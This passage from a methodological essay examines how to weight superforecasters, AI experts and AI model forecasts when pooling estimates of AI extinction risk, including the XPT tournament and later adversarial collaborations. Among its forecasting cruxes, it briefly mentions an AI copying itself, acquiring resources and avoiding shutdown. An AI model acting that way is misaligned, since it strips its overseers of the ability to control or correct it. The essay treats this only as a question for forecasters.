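Hierarchical models estimate the shared and personal variation together with the pooled answer, instead of taking the variation as given. *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation* (Albert, Donnet and colleagues, 2012) applied one to experts' estimates of how long doctoral students in a particular school take to submit their theses. A 2010 draft of the paper describes three levels of variation: between schools of thought, between experts within a school of thought, and in each expert's attempts to put an opinion into numbers. The first two correspond to τ² and σ². The model in this section includes the third in the personal error.

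To measure the third level, the researchers asked experts both for the shortest and longest times that 95 students in a hundred would need and for the number of students in a hundred who would finish within four years. Any inconsistency between an expert's answers reflects some of the noise. The XPT experiment in which members of the public gave very different answers in percentages and in "1 in X" form suggests that this kind of error can be very large for rare events.

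The draft proposes two ways of fitting the model. The first estimates the spread at each level from one set of answers and then combines the other set, so no answer is used twice. The second estimates everything at once, so the result reflects uncertainty about the spreads, but it needs more experts. For small groups, the researchers prefer the two-step method.

Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, also handle correlation by sorting experts into clusters. They adjust the experts' judgments using seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, so the model includes some evidence about the experts' errors as well as their opinions.

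### What people have measured

The most direct evidence on human experts comes from *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017), which examined every study in a Delft University of Technology database of expert judgment studies from many fields. Correlation between experts was more common than correlation between one expert's own answers. In the studies where experts' errors were correlated, modeling the correlation produced better forecasts than ignoring it. This is good evidence for modeling shared error in general, but it doesn't give a value of ρ for forecasts about extinction.

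Disease forecasters are an extreme case. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) analyzed models submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the Covid-19 pandemic. Combining the models improved accuracy by 34%, but would have improved it by 97% if they had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. The paper sorted 58 models into 20 clusters, one of which contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula above, those 14 models were equivalent to 1.15 independent ones.

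*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in forecasting crowds. If that range applied within each XPT camp and the camps' errors were independent, the superforecasters' share of the weight would be between 51% and 54% and the pooled estimate between 0.98% and 1.05%. This range is only a rough guide, because it comes from ordinary crowds and does not measure how correlated errors are between camps.

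The way researchers measure errors can also inflate the figure. Spiro's own calculations, which concern AI models, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast. Suppose that every event in a set has a true chance of 50% and that two forecasters each say 50%, give or take an independent error of 10 percentage points. Both forecasts will be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.96, even though the forecasters' actual mistakes are independent. Luck in the outcomes affects everyone's measured errors in the same way, so a correlation that includes it will overstate ρ.

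### A thousand runs of one AI model

AI forecasting systems are an extreme case. An analyst can ask one language model the same question a thousand times and collect a thousand forecasts that vary somewhat from run to run. Headcount weighting would give those forecasts about 90% of the weight in a pool with the XPT's 117 people.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, divided AI errors into a shared and a residual part, as the camp model does. They gave 15 small and medium-sized open-weight models 529 estimation problems, such as how much of something exists in the world, and collected 2.51 million answers. Because every problem had a known answer, they could measure each run's error in orders of magnitude. The shared part is a model's average error on a problem across all its runs, and the residual part is the difference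 between that average and the error of an individual run.

Shared error made up 90.6% of the error variance for the median model. With a correlation of 0.906, thirty runs are equivalent to 1.10 independent runs, and so are a thousand, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/0.906. Averaging thirty runs reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single run. The reduction would have been between 74% and 79% if the runs had been independent and unbiased on each problem.

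Switching to different models helped, but single answers from two different models still had an error correlation of 0.59, so thirty such answers are worth only 1.65 independent ones. Letting copies of a model debate for three rounds reduced the differences between their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Any human panel whose members reach agreement through discussion runs the same risk. Its ρ rises because σ² shrinks, while τ² may not shrink at all.

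Conversely, Fortuna and Bertalanič caution that a malfunctioning model lowers ρ without reducing the shared error, because its runs scatter more. A low ρ can therefore mean either that forecasters think independently or that their answers are noisy, which is one reason the XPT table has a column of camp errors. With answers as scattered as the XPT's, a camp error of a factor of 2.5 corresponds to a ρ of only 0.05.

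Stronger models give similar but less stark results. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten runs of a system based on GPT-5.1 and lowered its Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, by 6.6%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, averaged ten runs of their own system and lowered the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, or 3.6%. Most of the gain came from the first five runs. Repeated runs help, particularly because a single run can go wrong by missing a key news article, but additional runs soon add little.

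Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors. Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, although luck in the outcomes inflates the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids that problem by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The overlap was greater between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between related and unrelated models, so grouping AI systems by company may be unreliable.

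Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five runs among five models, with at most three runs of any one model, on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The best combination used two runs of a model they had trained for forecasting and one each of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate by itself, but leaving it out lowered the combined score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. With so few questions the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is what Lamberson and Page's result would predict.

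### AI forecasters as a third camp

How much weight to give AI forecasts has become a practical question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of mostly short-range questions. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models. The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation.

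Suppose an analyst adds a thousand runs of one such system to the XPT's two camps. Headcount weighting gives the system 90% of the weight, and equal-camp weighting gives it a third. In the variance model, its weight depends on its accuracy and on how many independent runs the thousand are worth, which is about one if ρ is 0.906 among the runs. If a single run were as noisy as a typical XPT participant, and ρ were 0.05 in the human camps, the system would get 4%. If the average of its runs were typically wrong by only a factor of five, it would get 18%.

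When outcomes are available, developers can fit the weights directly, without a model of shared error. Alur and colleagues combined their AI system's forecasts with prices from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, the best-fitting weights were 0.33 for the AI system and 0.67 for the market price. The combination had a Brier score of 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 and the system's 0.126. The system received a third of the weight, despite being less accurate than the market, because some of its errors differed from the market's.

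Those weights don't carry over to other questions, or even to other markets. On a smaller set from ForecastBench, the AI system's fitted weight was 0.87 (confidence interval 0.42 to 1.00), and adding the market price made the system's forecasts slightly worse. Similar short-range questions can give weights as far apart as 0.33 and 0.87, so it would be rash to use either for extinction by 2100.

An AI camp's forecasts may also repeat those of the human camps, because language models learn from human writing. Spiro found that before the release of ChatGPT, the models' average errors across five subject areas correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters, though five areas are too few to be sure. AI could also influence the forecasters who consult it. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the release. The human forecasts did move toward the models'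 answers, but no more than their general movement toward the correct outcome would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one estimated, so it can't rule out such influence. Treating AI and human errors as independent would be hard to defend for newer panels, whose members can consult a capable AI system before giving their own forecasts.

### Two camps and an unknown τ²

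Critics of the variance model can point out that its key quantity is unknown, and that two camps can't reveal it. The attempt is instructive. The XPT camps' medians differ by 0.91 orders of magnitude. Chance in who took part accounts for a standard error of about 0.46. If two independent camp errors account for the rest,

τ² = (0.91² − 0.46²)/2 = 0.31

so τ is about 0.55 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.6, and ρ is about 0.1. That looks like a reasonable answer, but it depends on a single difference between two numbers. A 95% confidence interval for τ runs from zero to about 20 orders of magnitude, which rules out almost nothing. More superforecasters or AI experts would not narrow it much. Only more camps would, and an analyst who creates them by splitting the existing ones runs into the partition problem again.

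A deeper flaw in the calculation is that it treats disagreement as a measure of error. If both camps had said 1%, τ would have been zero, even if the right answer were 0.01% or 30%. Agreement within a camp is just as ambiguous, since the XPT's 15 generalists may have given similar answers because they share a mistake or because they are right. Albert and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2010 draft. They say the quantity at the top of their hierarchy could be the truth, but they think it more realistic to read it as what the experts agree on.

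Fortuna and Bertalanič could tell error from opinion because they had 529 problems with known answers. Even then, their 0.906 describes how a model's errors vary over a collection of problems. On any one problem, the model's average error is fixed. Extinction by 2100 is one problem, and nobody can observe each camp's fixed error on it. τ² can therefore only express how large an error the analyst thinks a camp is liable to make on questions of this kind.

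Defenders of the model accept this and treat τ² as a judgment to be stated openly. They can choose a prior, a probability distribution over values of ρ, from evidence about other forecasts before looking at the answers, or they can report the estimate for a range of values, as in the XPT table. As ρ goes from 0.05 to 1, the estimate rises only from 0.92% to 1.07%, so anyone who accepts the other assumptions and thinks ρ is at least 0.05 doesn't need to know it precisely. Headcount weighting also depends on a judgment about ρ, because it assumes that ρ is zero, and few people would defend that assumption if they had to state it.

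This reply works less well when the camps may differ in ρ. Allowing each camp any value between 0.05 and 0.3 widens the range of estimates to between 0.53% and 1.9%, which is more than the gap between headcount and equal-camp weighting. An analyst who doesn't know which camp shares more of its error can average over the possibilities. If one camp has a ρ of 0.05 and the other 0.3, and each is equally likely to be the more correlated one, the best single set of weights gives superforecasters 52% of the weight and produces an estimate of 1.0%. Near-equal weights are then reasonable, but only because the analyst doesn't know which camp's errors are more alike. Good evidence about that would justify moving well away from equal weights.

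## The case for keeping the camps separate

Headcount weighting, equal-camp weighting and the variance model each produce a single estimate. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute doubts that anyone should calculate one. In his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he argues for publishing each camp's forecast and letting people who face a decision check whether the difference matters to them.

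### A right answer outside the range

Karger sees reasons to trust either camp. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though over short periods. AI experts may understand a fast-changing technology in ways that forecasting ordinary geopolitical questions doesn't teach. He objects to combining the two camps' estimates because a figure in the middle suggests that the right answer lies between them, and nobody knows whether it does.

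Both camps could be too high. Researchers know very little about whether people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a 1% chance, and this is hard to test because events that rare almost never happen. Both camps could also be too low. The experts most worried about these risks may have been too busy working on them to spend 50 hours on a tournament, although this concerns Karger less because the experts' answers resemble those in earlier surveys. The superforecasters who took part, by contrast, may worry more than superforecasters in general, since three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong.

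A weighted average of two estimates always lies between them, so changing the weights can't correct for both groups being too high or both being too low. If the right probability of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.01% or 20%, no weighting of the groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3% would produce it.

However, someone can average the two medians without believing that the truth lies between them. If both camps are as likely to be far too high as far too low, a middle figure may still be the best guess. Two medians printed side by side also suggest a range, much as an average suggests a single value. Karger's argument is a good reason to distrust all of these figures, but only a weak reason to prefer two medians to one average.

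A better reason is that merging loses information. Readers who have both medians can average them however they like, but they can't recover the medians from an average alone. A combined estimate of 1.07% could come from camps at 0.38% and 3%, or from two camps both at 1.07%.

Keeping the camps separate matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. If a government wants the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 to be below 5%, the superforecasters' median of about 2% already meets the target, while the AI experts' 12% would have to fall by more than half. Under the equal-camp log-odds average of 5.17%, a tiny reduction would be enough, which doesn't follow from either camp's forecast.

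### How the institute reports its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute mostly follows Karger's advice. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Hadshar did not combine the two groups' medians, explaining that the conclusions depend heavily on which group a reader expects to be more accurate. Hadshar leaves that judgment to the reader because there is little evidence about it for questions like these. The evidence has not become much clearer since, as the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on short-range questions.

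In the interview, Karger gave the further reason that policy debates often assume a risk is large enough to matter without anyone saying how large. With published figures for each group, people can say whether they are more or less worried than the experts or the superforecasters, and explain why.

The institute's AI panel has continued to keep the camps separate. Doing so makes little difference where they agree. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and experts have so far been relatively close on the risks AI poses in biology and cybersecurity.

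Reporting the camps separately still involves some merging. The XPT experts' median of 6% for extinction from all causes pools AI researchers with climate, nuclear and biological specialists, counting each person equally. A camp median also hides disagreement between members and each member's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that these each accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts among the experts on the AI panel.

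A writer with room for only one figure may also end up choosing a camp. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. To show how widely opinions vary, the paper contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction with the panel experts' figures for an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The comparison leaves out the superforecasters.

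#### A priority that both camps share

Some decisions are the same whichever camp is right. The XPT's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk among several topics, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. They also asked how participants would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. Participants answered before and after the tournament.

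The camps' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold, but Hadshar reports that both gave AI the largest share of additional money and researchers every time, with one exception. After the tournament, superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second. A funder could use these rankings to choose where to send the next grant without merging the camps' probabilities, but not to decide how much to spend in total, because the answers only show how participants would divide a fixed sum.

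### Clancy's two sets of results

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) is a full analysis that keeps the camps separate. Clancy, an economist at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm if it also lets small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. He studied pandemics rather than AI, but he faced the same kind of choice with two groups, up to 89 XPT superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts.

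He compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause makes people slightly poorer and less healthy in later decades, but delays the dangerous period by a year. He introduces the comparison with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. If U is the value of a lifetime and d is the extra yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic, one more year of danger costs 2dU, because a child who dies will never have the grandchild. A year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by 0.125% through higher income and by 0.261% through longer life. Science is therefore worth the danger if

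2dU < (0.125% + 0.261%) × U

The two sides are equal when d is about 0.2% a year. In Clancy's preferred full model, the break-even risk is 0.13%.

He derived d from each camp's forecasts. The experts' median probability of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10.25%, less than three times the superforecasters' median of 4%. The camps differed more about earlier dates and far more about extinction. The yearly risks he calculated differ by a factor of 18 for deaths and 143 for extinction.

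| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra yearly risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of $1 spent on science, leaving out extinction | $68 | $48 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The last two rows come from his preferred model. The value of a dollar is relative to giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It would be $69 if there were no new danger. The value of the future is in years of the present wellbeing of everyone alive.

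If extinction is left out, both camps' estimates imply that science is worth far more than it costs. The experts' estimate of the risk of death would have to be more than three times higher to change that. The break-even risk of 0.13% a year also helps with Karger's worry that both camps could be wrong, because anyone can compare it with their own estimate, even one outside the range of the two medians.

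Including extinction can reverse the conclusion, depending on how much the future is worth. Someone who values it at 1,000 years of present wellbeing should prefer a pause if the experts are right and oppose one if the superforecasters are. A pause is the worse choice on both forecasts at 50 years and the better choice on both at 100,000. These conclusions also hold in Clancy's simpler model, where the break-even value is 472 years on the experts' forecast and 91,000 on the superforecasters'.

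Clancy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that participants answered the extinction question only at the end of the tournament and had not debated it as thoroughly as other questions. The extinction forecasts, which can reverse his conclusion, are therefore among the least carefully considered ones he used.

### People who need a number

Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted both interviews, raised Clancy's report as an objection to Karger's position. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, she pointed out that people sometimes need a number for a calculation. Many of them won't form their own view of the risk, so they have to defer to somebody, and Clancy's results depended heavily on whom he deferred to. She wanted at least some guidance on which group deserves more weight.

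Karger replied that the best use of the forecasts is to check whether the result changes. If a conclusion about AI holds at both 0.3% and 3%, the analyst doesn't need to know which camp is right. If it changes, the analyst should be uncertain about it and reconsider how much to trust the analysis.

Using the wrong figures can change the result of this test. Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% as the medians for AI extinction, as does the web page *Expert Opinion*, but these are the medians for extinction from all causes. A policy that is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 0.5% would pass at both 6% and 1% but fail at 0.38%, the superforecasters' actual median for AI extinction.

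Karger's reply works well when the conclusion holds for both camps. If a policy's benefit rises steadily with the risk, a policy that is worthwhile at 0.38% and at 3% is also worthwhile at any risk in between, so headcount and equal-camp weighting must lead to the same conclusion. The reply is less helpful when the conclusion differs between the camps. The analyst can report uncertainty, but a government still has to decide whether to pass the law, and waiting also has consequences.

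Clancy did eventually weight the camps, giving the superforecasters a 3-in-4 chance of being right, partly because people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes may be more likely to become experts on them. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that it is already too late for the pace of science to affect when the danger begins. He also sees an even chance that faster science would reduce the risk by ending the dangerous period sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

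He declines to turn these chances into one overall value because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He recommends that funders treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals and pursue both.

He declined to average the two camps' extinction risks. With his 3-in-4 weight on the superforecasters, and leaving out the two even chances, the average would give a break-even value of the future of about 490 years in his preferred model. That is much closer to the experts' 95 years than to the superforecasters' 19,000, even though he trusts the superforecasters more. The experts' extinction risk is so much higher that it makes up most of the average even at a quarter of the weight.

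### Averaging the expected losses

Another reply to Rodriguez is that a decision can use both estimates without anyone merging them. Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that would remove a tenth of the risk of AI extinction by 2100, and it counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 units. If the probability of extinction is p, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by

0.1 × 1,000 × p = 100p

The safeguard's expected benefit is 0.38 units on the superforecasters' forecast and 3 units on the AI experts'. If it costs 1.5 units, it is worth buying only on the experts' forecast.

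An official who wants to respect both camps might average the two reductions, get 1.69 units and buy the safeguard. Nobody has published a merged probability, but the official has used one, because a probability of 1.69% would give exactly the same result. More generally, if camp k has weight v_k and the loss is L,

Σ v_k (L × p_k) = L × Σ v_k p_k

The loss is the same for both camps, so it factors out of the sum, leaving the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The official still has to choose between the two weightings. With headcount weights, the average reduction is only 1.03 units, and the official should not buy.

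The official also would not buy if they used the equal-camp log-odds average of 1.07%. In the expected-loss calculation, using that figure has the same effect as giving the AI experts 26% of the weight instead of half. The arithmetic mean is the right rule for someone who thinks one camp's probability is right but doesn't know which. The log-odds average makes more sense for someone who sees the two forecasts as noisy measurements of the same probability, with errors that multiply the odds.

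Refusing to state any weights doesn't avoid them. Buying the safeguard makes sense, on expected loss, only if the experts' weight is at least

(1.5 − 0.38)/(3 − 0.38) = 43%

and declining it makes sense only if their weight is no higher than that. Either decision therefore reveals something about the weights, even if the official never thought about them.

Some decision rules don't require weights. Minimax regret, for example, selects the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. If the official buys and the superforecasters are right, the government wastes 1.12 units. If the official declines and the experts are right, it misses a gain of 1.5 units, so the rule selects buying. It does so at any price below 1.69 units, the same limit that equal-camp weighting with the arithmetic mean would set. A different rule, which always plans for the worse forecast, in effect gives the experts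 all the weight.

Keeping the forecasts separate helps the official decide whether to investigate further. With equal weights, buying the safeguard now produces an average net gain of 0.19 units. If the official could first find out which camp was right, the government would buy only if the experts were right, for an average net gain of 0.75 units (half of 1.5). Finding out would therefore be worth up to 0.56 units, more than a third of the safeguard's price. If both camps had said 1.69%, buying now would produce the same 0.19 units, but there would be no disagreement to investigate. An official who saw only the merged figure couldn't tell the two situations apart.

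## What separates the camps

Finding out which camp is right about AI requires knowing why the camps disagree, and each possible explanation favors a different weighting. AI experts might know things that superforecasters don't. Members of a camp might have started from the same published figures. The tournament might have attracted unusually worried experts or unusually calm superforecasters. Or the two camps might see the world differently in ways that go well beyond AI.

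| Explanation | Effect on the forecasts | Weighting it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | People know things that others don't | Headcount if each person knows something different; extra weight for a camp whose members all know the same thing |
| Shared sources and anchors | Members of a camp start from the same figure | Equal camps |
| Selection into the camp | The participants are unlike the people they stand for | Neither, unless the analyst can correct the sample |
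| Differing worldviews | A general outlook shifts a person's answers on many questions | Equal weight for each outlook, or separate reporting |

All four can be partly true, and some of the evidence fits more than one of them.

### What four months of discussion changed

The XPT was a good test of whether private information separates the camps, because participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. In the first stage, when they forecast alone, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% among the AI experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. The final medians were 3% and 0.38%. The ratio between the camps' odds fell from about 13 to 8, so less than a fifth of the gap closed on a logarithmic scale.

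Both camps lowered their estimates after trading evidence. The superforecasters moved away from the experts' figure, and the gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell further. If each side had held important evidence that the other lacked, the two estimates should have moved toward each other. With the camps weighted equally, the log-odds average fell from 1.8% to 1.07%, about as large a change as switching between the two weightings makes.

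Participants have offered ordinary reasons for the lack of agreement. By the time the institute mixed the teams, people had been taking part for months and many had lost interest. The tournament also had 59 questions, which left little time for each. One participant recalled that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had disappointed before, and that he never got them to examine his reasons for disagreeing.

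Karger and colleagues have a less flattering explanation. They would find the result puzzling if participants had been sifting evidence methodically and updating on it, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In line with this explanation, strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts.

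The finding about long-range forecasts can also be explained without motivated reasoning. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it passes a certain level of ability will give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The misjudgment of other people's answers is harder to dismiss, because participants were competing to predict those answers accurately. It suggests that strong proponents thought their view was more common than it was.

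### Starting from the same figures

The background material on AI that every participant received listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, a range of 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. The AI experts' median was 6% at the start and 3% at the end, close to the most common figure on the list.

An anchor like this could easily lead many forecasters to make the same error. People who adjust a little from 5% will end up near 5% whether the right answer is 0.01% or 50%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that many others had treated the published 10% as the most alarming figure a sensible person could give. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into the structure of a forecast by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. That structure multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If it leaves out a route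 to disaster, or counts a step that isn't needed, everyone who copied it makes the same mistake.

But the superforecasters saw the same list, and their final estimate was a thirteenth of its most common figure. The list can explain the gap only if the experts trusted it more. Superforecasters may have discounted the estimates because many came from people connected with effective altruism. Anchoring can also explain only part of the experts' answers, most of which were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty rather than clustered near 5%.

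### Who took part, and who stayed

Selection could produce a gap between the camps even if neither knew more. The best-known sign of selection is that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that attendance alone determined people's estimates, so that attendees in both camps gave one typical answer and everyone else gave another. The experts had 33 percentage points more attendees, and that difference would have to account for the whole gap of 2.09 between the camps' log-odds. Attendees' log-odds would therefore have to be higher by

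2.09/0.33 = 6.3

This puts the typical attendee's estimate at about 55% and everyone else's at 0.2%. Only about one XPT participant in twenty answered 37% or higher, so on these figures meetup attendance cannot be the whole explanation. But the 42% covers experts in every field. If 80% of the AI experts had attended, the typical attendee's estimate would only have to be 5%, which is easy to believe.

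Dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 51% of the experts left the tournament early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been especially open to unorthodox ideas, since spending months on a forecasting contest is a more unusual choice for a researcher than for someone who already forecasts as a hobby. It is equally plausible that the most worried experts left first to return to their work.

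Selection may also have made the gap between the camps look smaller than it is. Karger thinks very worried experts and dismissive superforecasters may have stayed away, and including them would have widened the gap. Each camp's median could be too high or too low for the group it represents, and nobody knows the net effect.

Neither weighting corrects a biased sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. If an analyst added them to the XPT's two camps, the log-odds average would rise to 7.6% when weighted by headcount and to 6.1% when the three camps were weighted equally. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because the event's question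 is broader than the XPT's, but people who chose to attend an event about this book would strongly affect the result under either weighting. The analyst has to correct the sample, leave the group out or report it separately.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute's follow-up project, in April and May 2023, removed some of the XPT's weaknesses by having fewer people work on a single question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for their written reasoning. The researchers also chose 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, the researchers started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project,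 and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject well.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before the debate, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on AI and the future, and most of them later attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The two sides argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

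The researchers wanted to know whether the disagreement came from poor engagement, different expectations about the years up to 2030, different expectations about the longer term, or outlooks that had little to do with AI.

#### Understanding the other side

Poor engagement explains little of the disagreement between the groups. In a survey at the end, participants gave the best arguments on each side, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did. Both groups said the sceptics' best arguments included the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong. Both said the best reasons for concern included the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue human goals. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

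Neither group's median estimate changed much. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public reacted to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to the debate. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

This stubbornness also occurs outside AI. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave an answer too complicated to count as either.

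The result is strong evidence against one version of the private-information account, in which superforecasters are unconcerned about AI risk because they have never encountered the arguments for it. These sceptics had studied the arguments for weeks and could restate them. The result is weaker evidence about the concerned group, whose members spent less than half as long on the project and had no extra reading list. Some real information may also be impossible to put into an argument, such as a researcher's feel for how quickly AI systems improve or a forecaster's feel for how often alarming predictions fail, so 80 hours of discussion might not pass it on.

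#### Questions that resolve by 2030

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate, and collected quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely a yes was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the answer was yes.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of this would come from the concerned side, whose median would drop from 25% to 22.8% if the answer were no. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but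 the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

The effect is small partly because of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The sceptics' expected changes therefore had to be small on any question. The researchers also looked at questions one at a time and did not ask how people would react to several surprises together, so a run of bad news might close much more than 5% of the gap.

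Commonly discussed signs, such as faster near-term economic growth and many measures of AI ability, were poor cruxes. If AI came to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, for example, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, almost exactly their estimates at the end of the project.

In a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters, turning their ideas into 75 questions and having eight superforecasters rate them. Among the questions they compared with those on public forecasting sites, the most informative was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. On average, these superforecasters would find its answer about 6% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI will cause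 extinction. The superforecasters cared more about concrete harms, and the experts more about AI's abilities and whether researchers had learned to align AI with human goals.

Near-term questions did not divide the camps sharply, so much of the disagreement will probably outlast 2030. An analyst who starts with equal weights therefore can't rely on the answers to those questions to adjust them, and will need another basis for weighting the camps.

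#### The next thousand years

The two groups' near-agreement about the next thousand years comes from a survey that a participant suggested. The survey covered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 on a 10-point scale. The figures are median probabilities that at least one of these outcomes will happen.

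| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The periods do not add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.

The sceptics don't think AI is harmless. Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Some sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage.

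The groups disagreed most about whether AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, which the concerned group gave a 12% chance and the sceptics 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about a large fall in human wellbeing caused by people misusing AI, giving it a 4% chance against 2%.

The near-agreement on 30% and 40% is therefore weaker than it looks. The concerned group puts nearly all its probability before 2100, while the sceptics put most of theirs in later centuries, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. The groups can be close on the total and still disagree about almost everything that leads to it. The near-agreement does show that "worried" and "unworried" are poor names for the camps, which differ mostly over how fast things will go wrong and how.

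#### Outlooks that go beyond AI

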